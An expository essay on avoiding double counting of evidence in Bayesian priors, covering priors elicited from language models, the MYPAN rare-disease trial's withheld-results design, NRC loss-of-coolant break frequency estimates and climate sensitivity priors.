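Researchers who use language models to supply priors have worried about memorized data for some time. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked models such as GPT-4-turbo for a mean and standard deviation for each regression coefficient, using 100 versions of the prompt, and combined the answers into one prior. They checked for memorized data with two tests that other researchers had published in 2024, and they included a private dataset that could not have been in the training text. This dataset came from a study of people with dementia and covered 371 days on which a clinical test had either found or ruled out a urinary tract infection.

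Zou and Liu acknowledge that AutoElicit tests for memorized rows, the individual records in a dataset, but point out that a model can learn the conclusions without memorizing the rows. Standard datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials, which also give the direction of each effect. Likewise, if p in the attack-step example is constant, a model that has learned only the total of six successes in 20 tests has an overlap share of 1, even if it cannot reproduce the record of a single test.

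Zou and Liu's main safeguard was to use data newer than the model. They collected 1,434 sales of one- to three-family homes in New York City, recorded between May 20 and June 30, 2026, after the training cutoff of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They gave the model a description of eight features of the homes and used it to generate a prior for each coefficient. They then combined this prior with small samples of sales and predicted the log price of other homes, repeating this with 100 random splits of the data.

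Zou and Liu compared the results with conventional priors centered on zero, which assume that a feature has no effect until there is evidence otherwise. With samples of 20 sales, the language model's prior had a root mean squared error 5.8% lower than that of the best conventional prior, which takes its width from the data (1.011 against 1.074). The advantage fell to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and had disappeared by 100. Even with 20 sales, the two priors had nearly the same error (0.954 against 0.956) when they left out homes unlike those in the sample.

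Zou and Liu created an anonymized prior for comparison by replacing feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removing the problem description. With 20 sales, the prior based on the real names had a 5.7% lower error than the anonymized one, so the benefit came from the names. Claude Opus 4.7, which they tested on other datasets, returned the same standard normal distribution every time for anonymized features.

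The design excludes memorized records, because these sales had not happened when the training text ended, but the model could still have remembered general relationships, such as what buyers in New York have long paid more for. Zou and Liu tried to address this with newly generated data on three problems from physics and economics, including the loss of pressure in a pipe, and described each situation without giving the formula. The model's priors had the right direction for every relevant effect and exactly zero for the irrelevant ones, but the sizes were off. Zou and Liu see this as evidence of reasoning, but the formulas are standard textbook material, so recall may still have played a part.

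Remembered relationships are mostly harmless as far as double counting is concerned. Earlier sales are different evidence from the 1,434 new ones, so the overlap share with respect to the new sales is 0, and a good prior should reflect the earlier sales. The analyst would double count them if he also added them to his data. Similarly, a risk estimate from a model with a cutoff in September 2024 can reflect every incident up to that month without double counting, as long as the analyst updates it only with later incidents.

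A prior can be bad even without overlap. In 18 further problems, the language model's prior clearly improved predictions in six and made them considerably worse in four. Its stated uncertainty was also unreliable, with 95% intervals that contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. A human expert who has taken 20 tests into account should give a narrower distribution than one who hasn't, but because of this unreliability, the width of a language model's distribution is only weak evidence of overlap.

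Because the widths were unreliable, Zou and Liu kept only the model's central estimates and used the sample to set how much weight they get. In one test, this reduced the harm from a misleading prior about fourfold. But it uses the sample twice, first to set the prior's width and then to update the prior, which is a mild form of double counting. With 20 observations, the resulting 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, compared with 89% to 94% for priors that were wide from the start. Double counting is probably not the only reason for the low coverage, but these intervals are clearly too narrow for a risk model that depends on the upper tail.

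### Instructions to count each source once

When overlap is hard to rule out, an analyst could tell the model not to count anything twice. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind, which was to use only the earliest report from each source. They used 2,976 of the small artificial problems described earlier, each with three reports from each of two sources and a reliability of 65%. There were 744 problems for each of four levels of correlation between the errors in a source's reports. The prompt contained everything needed to calculate the exact posterior.

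For Claude Haiku 5.5, how much the instruction helps depends on the evidence. The error in the table is the mean squared distance from the exact posterior.

| Correlation within a source | Error without the instruction | Error with the instruction | Answers that followed it, of 744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 727 |
| 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 647 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 702 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 729 |

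Without the instruction against overcounting, Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of correlation, so the instruction could help. Haiku followed it about equally often when the reports were independent and when they were copies, but its error tripled in the first case and almost vanished in the second. The instruction made Haiku overcorrect wherever the later reports contained new information.

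Whether a model follows the instruction is a poor guide to whether its estimates improve. Without the instruction, all but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact posterior, so following it could only make them less accurate unless the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 problems with independent reports, yet its error fell from 0.079 to 0.065, because its original answers had stayed too close to the starting probability and the instruction happened to move them in the right direction. Across the four models, the instruction increased the average error by 0.026 when reports were independent and reduced it by 0.008 when they were copies.

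A gentler note worked better for the models that were already accurate. It explained that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did not increase the error by more than 0.0002 in any of the four models. But when the reports were copies, it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the stronger note.

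These results depend on information that an analyst rarely has. With the exact parameters, Opus and Sol both came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in all 998 problems. When Shao and colleagues withheld the parameters and described the degree of dependence in words, Opus did so in 319 problems and Sol in 435. More importantly, the prompt contained every report and labeled its source, whereas evidence absorbed in training has no such label. To avoid counting that evidence twice, a model would have to recognize that a report in the prompt had already shaped its starting estimate, which the experiment didn't test. Experiments on people told to disregard information give little reason for optimism.

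Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.1 repeat a 2019 expert survey on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then repeated it with newer observations in the prompt. The median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Lorenz and Fritz present this as an update on evidence that the original panel never saw, but the observations came out in 2023, before GPT-5.1's cutoff, so the model may have counted them twice. If it had already taken them fully into account, its estimates should not have moved, and the whole drop is double counting. If it had taken them into account only partly or not at all, some or all of the drop is a proper update. Using a model with a cutoff before 2023 would make the result easier to interpret.

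### Keeping the evidence out

The most dependable remedy is to choose a model whose training cutoff predates the evidence, or to update only with evidence newer than the cutoff. The evidence should be dated from when information about it first appeared, which can easily be before the final publication, as with the early version of Cybench. A company may also fine-tune a model on material from after the stated cutoff, so the analyst should leave a margin between the cutoff and the evidence.

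Models with early training cutoffs tend to be less capable, and they lack useful background knowledge that would not cause double counting. An analyst also can't measure how much some evidence matters by asking an older and a newer model the same question, because different models disagree for many other reasons.

A model that can search the web can draw on information published up to the day it answers, whatever its training cutoff. The analyst should therefore turn search off, although this can make its forecasts less accurate. Lorenz and Fritz note that retrieving current information is one of the ways language models have come close to the accuracy of human forecasting crowds. As a compromise, the analyst can supply a fixed evidence dossier and keep a copy. The analyst then knows exactly what the prompt added and can leave it out of the update.

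Anonymizing descriptions removes useful knowledge along with the overlap. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. (A negative value is not surprising, because someone who guesses the average of the remaining scores will guess lower when the missing score is high.) Most of the accuracy came from the agents' names, which might also prompt the model to recall a memorized result.

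Hiding names may not be enough. Zou and Liu gave the columns of the New York data neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, the model's prior followed the descriptions. An incident report could likewise be recognizable from its details without the company's name. Anonymization is therefore more useful as a check than as a way to get estimates. A large gap between the named and anonymized answers shows that the model used what it had learned about the names, but not whether that included the evaluation in question.

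Analysts can also withhold evaluation results from publication until the elicitation is over. This works with any model, even one with web search, as long as nobody leaks the results. AutoElicit's private medical data offered the same protection. Leaving published results out of the prompt is much weaker, because they remain in the training text. However, withholding results prevents other researchers from checking them, and it is rarely possible for incidents, which tend to become public before analysts can decide whether to withhold them.

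## A rare-disease trial that collected opinions before showing data

The organizers of MYPAN, a clinical trial in children with polyarteritis nodosa, withheld unpublished results from human experts in this way. The disease is an inflammation of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million and is nearly always fatal without treatment. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, is effective but can cause infertility and cancer. Doctors expected a newer drug, mycophenolate mofetil, to be safer and almost as effective. They would prefer it unless its six-month remission rate was more than ten percentage points lower than cyclophosphamide's.

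A conventional trial would need 513 patients for each drug, and Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* that recruiting them would take well over 30 years. MYPAN's target was 40 patients in total. Such a small trial can't outweigh a strong prior, so any double counting in the prior would affect the conclusion.

### Two days of questions

Fifteen specialists from the European Union and Turkey attended a two-day meeting. The organizers first summarized the evidence on treatments, including trials in adults with the disease. They then taught the experts some Bayesian statistics, with practice on a jar of colored blocks. Each expert answered four main questions:

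- What is the six-month remission rate on cyclophosphamide?
- What rate are you 75% sure that the true rate exceeds?
- What is the chance that the remission rate on mycophenolate is higher?
- What is the chance that the rate on cyclophosphamide is higher by more than ten percentage points?

Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014) explain in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* how these answers become distributions. The first two determine a beta distribution for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide. The last two determine a normal distribution for the difference between the drugs, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)). Together, these distributions imply one for the remission rate on mycophenolate. Each expert checked the fitted curves with a statistician and could change their answers. The group then discussed the answers, reflected overnight,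 and settled on 70%, 50%, 30% and 30% the next morning.

The organizers waited until then to introduce MYCYC, a completed but unpublished trial of the same two drugs. Its 140 patients, all but eight of them adults, had a related disease, ANCA-associated vasculitis. The organizers described the design and the patients but held back the results. For each drug, they asked how likely it was that the remission rate was higher in MYCYC patients than in MYPAN patients, and how likely it was that the MYPAN rate was higher by more than ten percentage points. After the group agreed on its answers, the organizers revealed that 52 of 70 patients (74%) had achieved remission on cyclophosphamide and 51 of 70 (73%) on mycophenolate.

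Asking experts how relevant a trial is before showing them its results prevents a second kind of double use. Experts who already know the results may call the trial relevant because it agrees with their opinions, and the data would then influence both the estimate and the weight the data get.

### How far the distributions moved

The statisticians updated the experts' distributions with the MYCYC results.

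| | Before the results | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely remission rate, cyclophosphamide (90% interval) | 70% (30% to 91%) | 74% (51% to 86%) |
| Most likely remission rate, mycophenolate (90% interval) | 65% (21% to 90%) | 71% (45% to 85%) |
| Equivalent sample size, cyclophosphamide rate | 5 patients | 17 patients |
| Equivalent sample size, difference between drugs | 39 patients per drug | 48 patients per drug |

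The 70 patients on each drug added the weight of only 12 patients to the cyclophosphamide estimate and nine per drug to the comparison. The reason lies in the experts' answers about relevance. The statistical model assumes that, for each drug,

log-odds of remission in MYCYC = log-odds of remission in MYPAN + λ,

where λ is the unknown difference between the two groups of patients. For cyclophosphamide, the answers gave λ a normal distribution with a mean of 0.12 and a variance of 0.86. If the true rate in MYPAN were 70%, the experts would thus have given the rate in MYCYC about a two-thirds chance of lying between 51% and 87%. With such a loose connection, more patients would hardly have helped. By a rough calculation from the same answers, an enormous MYCYC trial would have raised the equivalent sample size for cyclophosphamide to 18 instead of 17.

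Double counting would go beyond this limit. Suppose the experts had already known the MYCYC results on the first day and had stated the distributions in the right-hand column then. If the statisticians had applied the same update to those distributions, the equivalent sample size for cyclophosphamide would have risen from 17 to about 26, but the most likely rate would barely have changed.

The effect on the decision could be larger. In the real update, the probability that mycophenolate is at most ten points worse rose from 70% to 77%. Counting the same data again would raise it to roughly 80%. One decision rule that Hampson and colleagues examine recommends the drug if this probability exceeds 80% at the end of the trial. Double counting would therefore bring the probability to about that threshold before the trial had treated any children. The prior would then outweigh the data from the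 20 patients on each drug, because it would carry as much information as more than twice as many patients.

### Comparing the update with the experts' own view

Hampson and colleagues write that the MYCYC results were "genuinely unknown to the experts" before the meeting, and that this let them separate the contribution of these data from the rest of the experts' opinion. In this procedure, the analyst records the experts' opinion, reveals the withheld data, calculates the update, and asks the experts whether the result matches what they now believe.

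If the experts hadn't seen the data, their answers reflected their beliefs, and the model is right about the trial's relevance, the experts' updated opinion should match the formula's result. A gap means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. If the formula raises the most likely rate on mycophenolate from 65% to 71% but the experts still say 65%, they may have known the results all along, in which case the analyst should drop the update. But they may also consider MYCYC less relevant than they had said, or underreact to evidence, as many of the psychologists did in the experiment by van den Akker and colleagues. If the experts move further than the formula, their first distribution was probably too narrow or they had understated the trial's relevance. The analyst can't tell from the size of the gap which explanation is right, and so has to ask the experts for their reasons.

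No gap was reported in MYPAN between the experts' views and the calculated update. The experts could have discarded the MYCYC data, but they kept them and adopted the updated distributions. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the statisticians showed them the calculated curves and asked whether these looked right. After two days with four statisticians, the fifteen doctors may have been reluctant to disagree. A stricter test would have each expert privately answer the original four questions again after seeing the MYCYC data but before seeing the calculated update.

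### The evidence dossier

The organizers presented the adult trials on the first day, and the experts took them into account in their first answers. The statisticians could therefore no longer add those trials as data, although they could still add MYCYC. Many organizers summarize such earlier evidence in writing, in an evidence dossier.

The dossier is a standard part of elicitations that follow the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials and found that more than half used some version of SHELF.

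*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how a SHELF meeting works. After some training, the experts declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are relying on. Each expert then gives a range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits distributions to these and shows them to the group. Finally, the group agrees on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after hearing the whole discussion.

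The declaration of evidence is meant to alert the facilitator to possible biases, but an analyst can also use it as a record of overlap. The impartial observer makes it easier for overlap to spread from one expert to the group. If one expert mentions an unpublished result, the observer has heard it too, so the group's distribution should reflect it even if the other experts hadn't known about it.

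An analyst preparing a dossier must choose between showing a piece of evidence to the experts and using it in the formal update. Case reports and knowledge of how a drug works belong in the dossier, because their likelihoods are hard to write down. Counts from a well-described trial are better candidates to withhold for the update. MYPAN roughly followed this division, although the adult trials could have been either shown to the experts or withheld.

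The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* is part of the guidance in *Expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which covers estimating how long patients survive beyond the period of a trial. The template has a section for the main trial's survival data, because experts need to see the data to extrapolate from them. But it does not warn that an analyst would count the trial twice by then using the experts' distribution for ten-year survival as a prior in a model fitted to the same data.

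Researchers disagree about whether to show experts earlier results, but for another reason. Morgan and colleagues report that some worry experts will treat the elicitation as a test that requires them to match the dossier. Others value training exercises as a way to reduce bias. Morgan and colleagues consider preparation essential, partly because it gets experts to consider all the evidence instead of only what they already know.

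They also point out that organizers can't be sure that experts have read a dossier they received in advance. If an expert didn't read it and the update leaves out its contents, neither that expert's prior nor the update includes that evidence. Going through the dossier together at the start of the meeting reduces this risk and lets the experts name studies that the organizers missed.

### Working back from imagined results

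Few analysts have a finished, relevant and unpublished trial available. *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (Ouyang, Eng and colleagues, 2024) uses imagined results instead. Experts say in advance what they would conclude from specified data, as in the conditional forecasts of AI test results, but here the analyst uses their answers to work back to a prior.

The analyst first writes possible trial results with different outcomes and sample sizes. For each one, the expert gives only a single best estimate of the true value. The analyst then searches for the prior whose posterior means come closest to the expert's answers. Finally, the expert sees where their answers conflict and can revise them.

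With normal distributions, the posterior mean is approximately

(m × prior mean + n × observed mean) / (m + n),

where n is the number of patients in the imagined trial and m is the prior's equivalent sample size. Suppose that an expert expects no change without data, but would estimate an improvement of 5 meters after seeing an average of 10 meters in ten patients. She gives the data half the weight, so m is 10. After 30 patients with the same average, she should say 7.5 meters. If she says 6, her answers don't fit a single prior exactly, and the analyst chooses the one that minimizes the discrepancies.

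Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to Walk 'n Watch, a Canadian-led trial of an exercise program for people recovering from a stroke. Hospitals switched from usual care to the program in stages, which makes it hard to separate the program's effect from other changes over time. A prior for those other changes can help. Ten clinicians estimated the change between 2021 and 2022 in how far patients on usual care could walk in six minutes. They answered once without data and once for each of 15 imagined results, which combined samples of 10, 30 or 100 patients with average changes from −30 to +30 meters.

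The inferred prior means ranged from −30.8 to 3.8 meters. Many of the clinicians gave inconsistent answers at first, with a typical discrepancy of up to 21.7 meters between an expert's answers and the best-fitting prior. Seven revised their answers after written feedback. Of the five whose discrepancy had started above about 6 meters, four reduced it to below 4. The most consistent expert, however, had answered that their view would stay the same whatever the data showed, which implies complete certainty. Ouyang and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a credible prior. Some experts felt pressured to revise, so part of the improvement may reflect compliance with the feedback.

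Ouyang and colleagues argue that existing methods never test whether the calculated posterior matches what the expert would believe. This overlooks MYPAN, where the experts reviewed their updated distributions, though less rigorously. Imagined results allow the test to take place before any real data arrive. But they can't remove evidence the expert already has, because each answer combines the imagined data with everything else the expert knows.

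### Informal knowledge and missing evidence

The clinicians in the Walk 'n Watch study gave their opinions before seeing any outcome data, but the trial was already running and four of them were involved with participating hospitals. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' experience during the trial could influence their judgments. For example, a physical therapist who has noticed that patients are recovering more slowly than last year knows something about the outcome the trial will measure, even without seeing its data.

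Some MYPAN experts may also have known the MYCYC results before giving their priors, since MYCYC was about to be published and specialists in rare diseases tend to know each other. Before they were shown the data, their interval for remission on cyclophosphamide ran from 30% to 91%. This is somewhat reassuring, because it would be surprisingly wide for a group that knew the outcome of 70 similar patients. But the experts connected the two trials so loosely that even full knowledge of MYCYC would have narrowed the interval only to between 51% and 86%. It would also be hard to detect a single expert who had heard a rumor about the results.

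Experts may also give worse answers when evidence is withheld. With the evidence, they might notice, for example, that a subgroup of adult patients resembles the children more closely than other adults do, which the single parameter λ can't express. MYPAN limited this problem by showing experts everything about the trial except its results. Experts may still misjudge something that the results would have made obvious, which is a good reason to let them see the results afterward and comment. If their comments lead to revised answers, the analyst should keep both versions, because the revised answers reflect the data.

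### Withholding results of AI evaluations

To use the same design for AI risk, the developer or testing institute that holds the results of a completed evaluation would have to withhold the scores, the transcripts and any summary until the experts had answered. It would also have to withhold any decisions that reveal the results. If a company delays a model's release or adds new safeguards after a test, an attentive expert can guess how the test went. People who ran the evaluation can't serve on the panel. An urgent invitation to discuss one capability could also be a hint, so the organizers might ask about several.

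The experts should still see the full design, including the tasks, the model, the time allowed and the scoring, so that they can judge relevance as the MYPAN panel did. For the attack step, an analyst could ask them for the chance that real attackers succeed more often than the evaluation team, and the chance that the attackers' success rate is more than ten percentage points lower than the team's. Whoever holds the results should deposit them with a third party before the meeting, because a developer that can choose afterwards which evaluation to reveal may pick a reassuring one.

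Keeping the results secret for two days is a small request, since publication often takes longer anyway. If the results are alarming, the holder can immediately tell the people who have to act on them, because only the panel must not know.

Accounting for how relevant the evidence is could change the update as much as avoiding double counting does. The earlier calculation gave each of the 20 attack tests full weight, as if the evaluation team had the same chance of success as a real attacker. If experts considered the link between the tests and real attacks as loose as the one between MYCYC and MYPAN, the tests would count as far fewer than 20 observations, even if they were counted only once.

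## Separating evidence by date in reactor safety and climate science

Organizers can withhold results from experts only while the results are secret. Reactor accidents and global temperatures are public, so analysts in those fields have separated the evidence by date instead. Some let experts use everything known so far to form their priors, then update those priors only with later data. Others start from an estimate written before the data existed.

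### What the pipe-break panel knew

Water carries heat away from the core of a nuclear reactor. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. US plants must have emergency cooling that can cope with a complete break of the largest pipe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to reconsider this rule because such a break is extremely unlikely, and it needed to know how often breaks of each size occur. No medium or large break had ever happened, so the NRC asked a panel of twelve specialists to estimate the frequencies. It published their estimates in 2008 in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829).

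The NRC gave the panel all the evidence it could find, including earlier studies, drawings of the pipes, counts of the welds, and databases of cracks and leaks. Four panelists also calculated base cases, which are break frequencies for a few precisely defined conditions. Two of them relied mainly on physical models of how cracks grow, and the other two on operating experience. One of the latter two, William Galyean, found no breaks leaking more than 100 gallons a minute in 2,647 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor) up to April 2003. This count excluded ruptured steam generator tubes, which are more common and which the NRC handled as a separate base case. He combined this record with a prior meant to contain as little information as possible, which amounts to dividing half an event by about 2,600 reactor-years. The result was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ breaks per reactor-year, or about one in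 5,000 reactor-years. He then split this total among the plant's systems according to where cracks and leaks had occurred.

The base case was therefore already a posterior that included the whole US operating record. The NRC asked the panelists for ratios to a base case rather than for frequencies, so their answers included that record too. In an NRC example, a panelist judges that one cooling system is 100 times as likely as the base case to have a small break, but only five times as likely to have a very large one. For each ratio, the panelists gave a middle value and two bounds, with a 5% chance that the true ratio lay beyond each bound. The NRC expected ratios to be more accurate because engineers compare pipes more often than they estimate absolute frequencies.

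The ratios also make the overlap easy to trace. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development* (2004) reports that almost all the panelists anchored their answers to some form of operating experience. An analyst can therefore safely set the overlap share at 1 for the record up to 2003.

The panel estimated how often a pressurized water reactor, a common type that keeps its water under enough pressure to stay liquid, would have a break equivalent to a hole at least seven inches across. The combined median was 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the mean 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, with a 90% interval from 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. The mean, equivalent to one such break in about 625,000 reactor-years, is five times the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. These figures are geometric averages across the panelists, and the NRC warns that other ways of averaging give considerably higher means.

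There was enough operating experience with small breaks to compare the record with the panel's answers. Excluding steam generator tubes, the record up to 2006 implied 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ small breaks a year in pressurized water reactors, but the panel's mean was 1.9 × 10⁻³, nearly five times as high. The panelists were worried about a form of cracking that had only recently become common, which affects certain metals under stress in hot reactor water. Updating their answer with the earlier record would count that record twice. It would also weaken the panel's main contribution, recognizing that the record might understate the current risk.

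### Adding only the later years

Suppose a panel that has seen 2,500 reactor-years without a break states a Gamma(0.5, 1,000 reactor-years) prior for the break rate. Another 2,000 reactor-years then pass without a break. The correct update adds only those 2,000, because the panel had already seen the first 2,500 when it stated its prior.

| Reactor-years added to the elicited distribution | Result | Mean rate per reactor-year | Chance of a break in the next 1,000 reactor-years |
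|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gamma(0.5, 1,000) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% |
| 2,000 later | Gamma(0.5, 3,000) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 13% |
| 2,000 later and 2,500 earlier | Gamma(0.5, 5,500) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |

Adding the earlier years again reduces the mean by 45%. Years without a break leave the gamma distribution's first parameter at 0.5, so every percentile also falls by 45%, and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median is the same in all three rows. Engineers usually plot such frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where the double-counted distribution would be as wide as the correct one, only lower, so a reviewer could easily miss the error.

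Experts who have seen 2,500 reactor-years may state a distribution with the weight of only 1,000 because they have good reasons to discount the record, such as changes in the plants or a new form of cracking. An analyst who assumes they overlooked much of the record and adds the missing 1,500 may undo that discount.

### Four years of new data

Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, proposed an update of this kind. They used the panel's answers to derive a distribution of small-break frequencies for the NRC's standard risk models. For pressurized water reactors it was Gamma(0.382, 195.2 reactor-years), with a mean of 1.96 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Because the panel had answered between 2003 and February 2004, Eide and his colleagues assumed its knowledge ended around 2003 and updated the distribution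 with data from 2004 to 2007 only. The reactors had no small breaks in that period, during which they sustained a chain reaction for a total of 252.1 reactor-years. The updated distribution was Gamma(0.382, 447.3 reactor-years), with a mean of 8.54 × 10⁻⁴.

Eide and colleagues had a longer record available, with 1,179 reactor-years and no small breaks since 1988. If they had added all of it, the mean would have been 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of their figure. That is lower than the 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ they calculated from the same record without the panel, even though the panel had put the risk higher. This happens because the panel's distribution was wide enough to give considerable probability to very low rates, and a long record without breaks makes those rates more probable. A high prior mean therefore does little to limit the effect of double counting if the prior is also very uncertain.

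Starting the update in 2004 also made one disputed case irrelevant to it, because the panel had already been able to consider that case. In 1991 a pressurized water reactor had a leak that averaged about 80 gallons a minute but briefly reached about 130, while the threshold for a small break is 100. The NRC counted the leak as a small break in the panel's study, but the database that Eide and colleagues used did not. Including it would have tripled the estimate based on the record alone, to 1.27 × 10⁻³.

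The NRC published the final report on the panel's estimates in April 2008. An analyst who took that as the panel's knowledge date would have discarded all 252.1 reactor-years of new data. This error wastes evidence but doesn't count anything twice. Assuming too early a knowledge date is worse, because some of the data treated as new will already have influenced the panel's estimates and will be counted again.

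Eide and colleagues kept the panel's small-break estimate for boiling water reactors, the other main type in the United States, because the data from those reactors alone gave a higher figure. The reactors had also had no small breaks since 1988, but their record was shorter. Under Bayes' rule, any further years without a break should lower the estimate. Leaving it unchanged is cautious, but an analyst who updates only when the data seem to conflict with the experts' estimate is not following the rule.

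### Cracks as evidence about breaks

New data can change an estimate much only if they are informative enough. For the frequency of breaks larger than six inches in pressurized water reactors, Eide and colleagues derived a Gamma(0.295, 109,100 reactor-years) distribution, with a mean of 2.70 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Another 2,000 reactor-years without such a break would lower the mean by less than 2%. US pressurized water reactors would need more than 30 years to add that much operating time at their 2004 to 2007 pace.

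Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) updated the panel's figures in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, using data on cracks and leaks, which are much more common than breaks. The NRC requested the work because of a proposal to let plants use more highly enriched fuel. Sallaberry and colleagues calculated the rates of cracks and leaks per weld from 1970 to 2004, then updated them with US data from 2005 to mid-2024.

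They also needed the probability that a crack or leak turns into a break. For this they kept the panel's judgment from 2004, dividing the panel's median break frequency by the median rate of cracks and leaks up to 2004. They combined the result with the updated rates in a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in both. Roughly speaking, the calculation is

updated break frequency = 2004 break frequency × (updated rate of cracks and leaks / rate up to 2004).

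The cracks and leaks before 2004 had influenced the panel. Dividing by the rate of those events removes their influence if the panel's estimates were proportional to that rate. The updated rate then includes the older events once. If Sallaberry and colleagues had treated the whole record since 1970 as new evidence about the panel's break frequency, they would have counted the first 34 years twice.

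The updated frequencies were at least ten times lower than the panel's for the three largest classes of break, which include the seven-inch break. If the same is true of the mean for the seven-inch break, it drops from 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ or less. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the reduction to better water chemistry, more inspections, more resistant materials and treatments that relieve stress in the metal. The panel had instead expected the mean for this break to rise to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ by the time the average plant was 40 years old. The NRC attributed that increase largely to uncertainty about the future and concern about forms of damage nobody had yet seen.

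Separate physical simulations by Sallaberry and colleagues gave break frequencies within or below the range of the panel's base cases. These results support the view that the risk has not risen since 2004, but they are weaker evidence that it has fallen tenfold.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it still uses the chance of a crack becoming a break implied by the panel in 2004. More frequent inspections may have lowered that chance by finding cracks earlier, but the cracks that still form despite better materials could be more dangerous than the average crack used to be. A new panel could reconsider the chance, but its members would already know about the two decades of experience since 2004, so the analyst could not use that experience to update the new panel's break frequencies and would have to wait for more data.

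### An estimate from 1975

Sometimes the analyst doesn't have to wait, because a suitable estimate from before the data already exists. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 included the nuclear industry's first systematic analysis of pipe failures. Reactors then had fewer than 200 years of commercial operation in total, so the study relied mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines. According to the NRC, it estimated 3 × 10⁻³ small breaks a year. A 1999 study for the NRC, *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, updated this estimate with data from the years since 1975, when no small breaks had occurred, and obtained 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

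That is a reduction by a factor of 7.5. If the starting distribution was gamma, the later years carried 6.5 times as much weight as the 1975 estimate. The pipelines had been built and inspected to lower standards than reactor pipes, but with this much later data, the difference mattered little. With only a few years of new data, the updated estimate would still have depended mostly on the pipelines.

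Another NRC study had already updated the 1975 estimate with the early years of that quiet period. The analysts in 1999 updated the original estimate with the whole period since 1975, so they counted each year once. Updating the intermediate estimate with the whole period would have counted the early years twice. This mistake is possible even without experts, so every published risk estimate should come with a list of the data it includes.

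### How much the planet warms

Climate scientists have argued about older estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Past warming doesn't rule out high values very well, because air pollution has hidden part of the warming by reflecting sunlight and the oceans are slow to heat up. The probability of a very high sensitivity therefore depends heavily on the prior.

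One way to get a prior for climate sensitivity is to ask climate scientists. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews in which 16 of them gave probability distributions for it, and other researchers later built a prior from the answers. Critics objected that the scientists already knew the temperature record, so updating the prior with that record would count it twice and make a very high sensitivity look less probable than it should. Partly for this reason, some researchers preferred a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal ranges of temperature up to some maximum.

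James Annan and Julia Hargreaves rejected the uniform prior in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). A uniform prior does not draw on the experts' knowledge of the data, but it is far from neutral. If it runs from 0°C to 20°C, for example, it assigns a 70% probability to a sensitivity above 6°C, which hardly any climate scientist would accept.

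Annan and Hargreaves answered the objection about double counting by using older estimates, including the Charney report. A group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney wrote it for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1979 and estimated climate sensitivity at near 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C. The group relied mainly on early climate models and physical reasoning. Most of the warming since the 19th century had not yet happened, so the estimate can't reflect it. At the time of Annan and Hargreaves's paper, many estimates put the probability of a sensitivity above 6°C at more than 5%. With priors that they considered reasonable, they found a 95% upper limit close to 4°C, and certainly well below 6°C.

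A simplified calculation shows how double counting can make high values seem less likely. A probable error traditionally marks the range that contains the true value half the time, so the Charney estimate can be written as a normal distribution with a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of about 2.2°C. Suppose that observations after 1979, taken alone, give an estimate of 2.5°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. These observations are invented, and the normal distributions are used for convenience, although they allow negative values. Updating the Charney estimate with these observations gives a mean of 2.7°C and a 95th percentile of 4.7°C. If an expert in 1995 had already made this update and the analyst applied the same observations to her answer, the mean would be about 2.6°C, but the 95th percentile would drop to 4.2°C.

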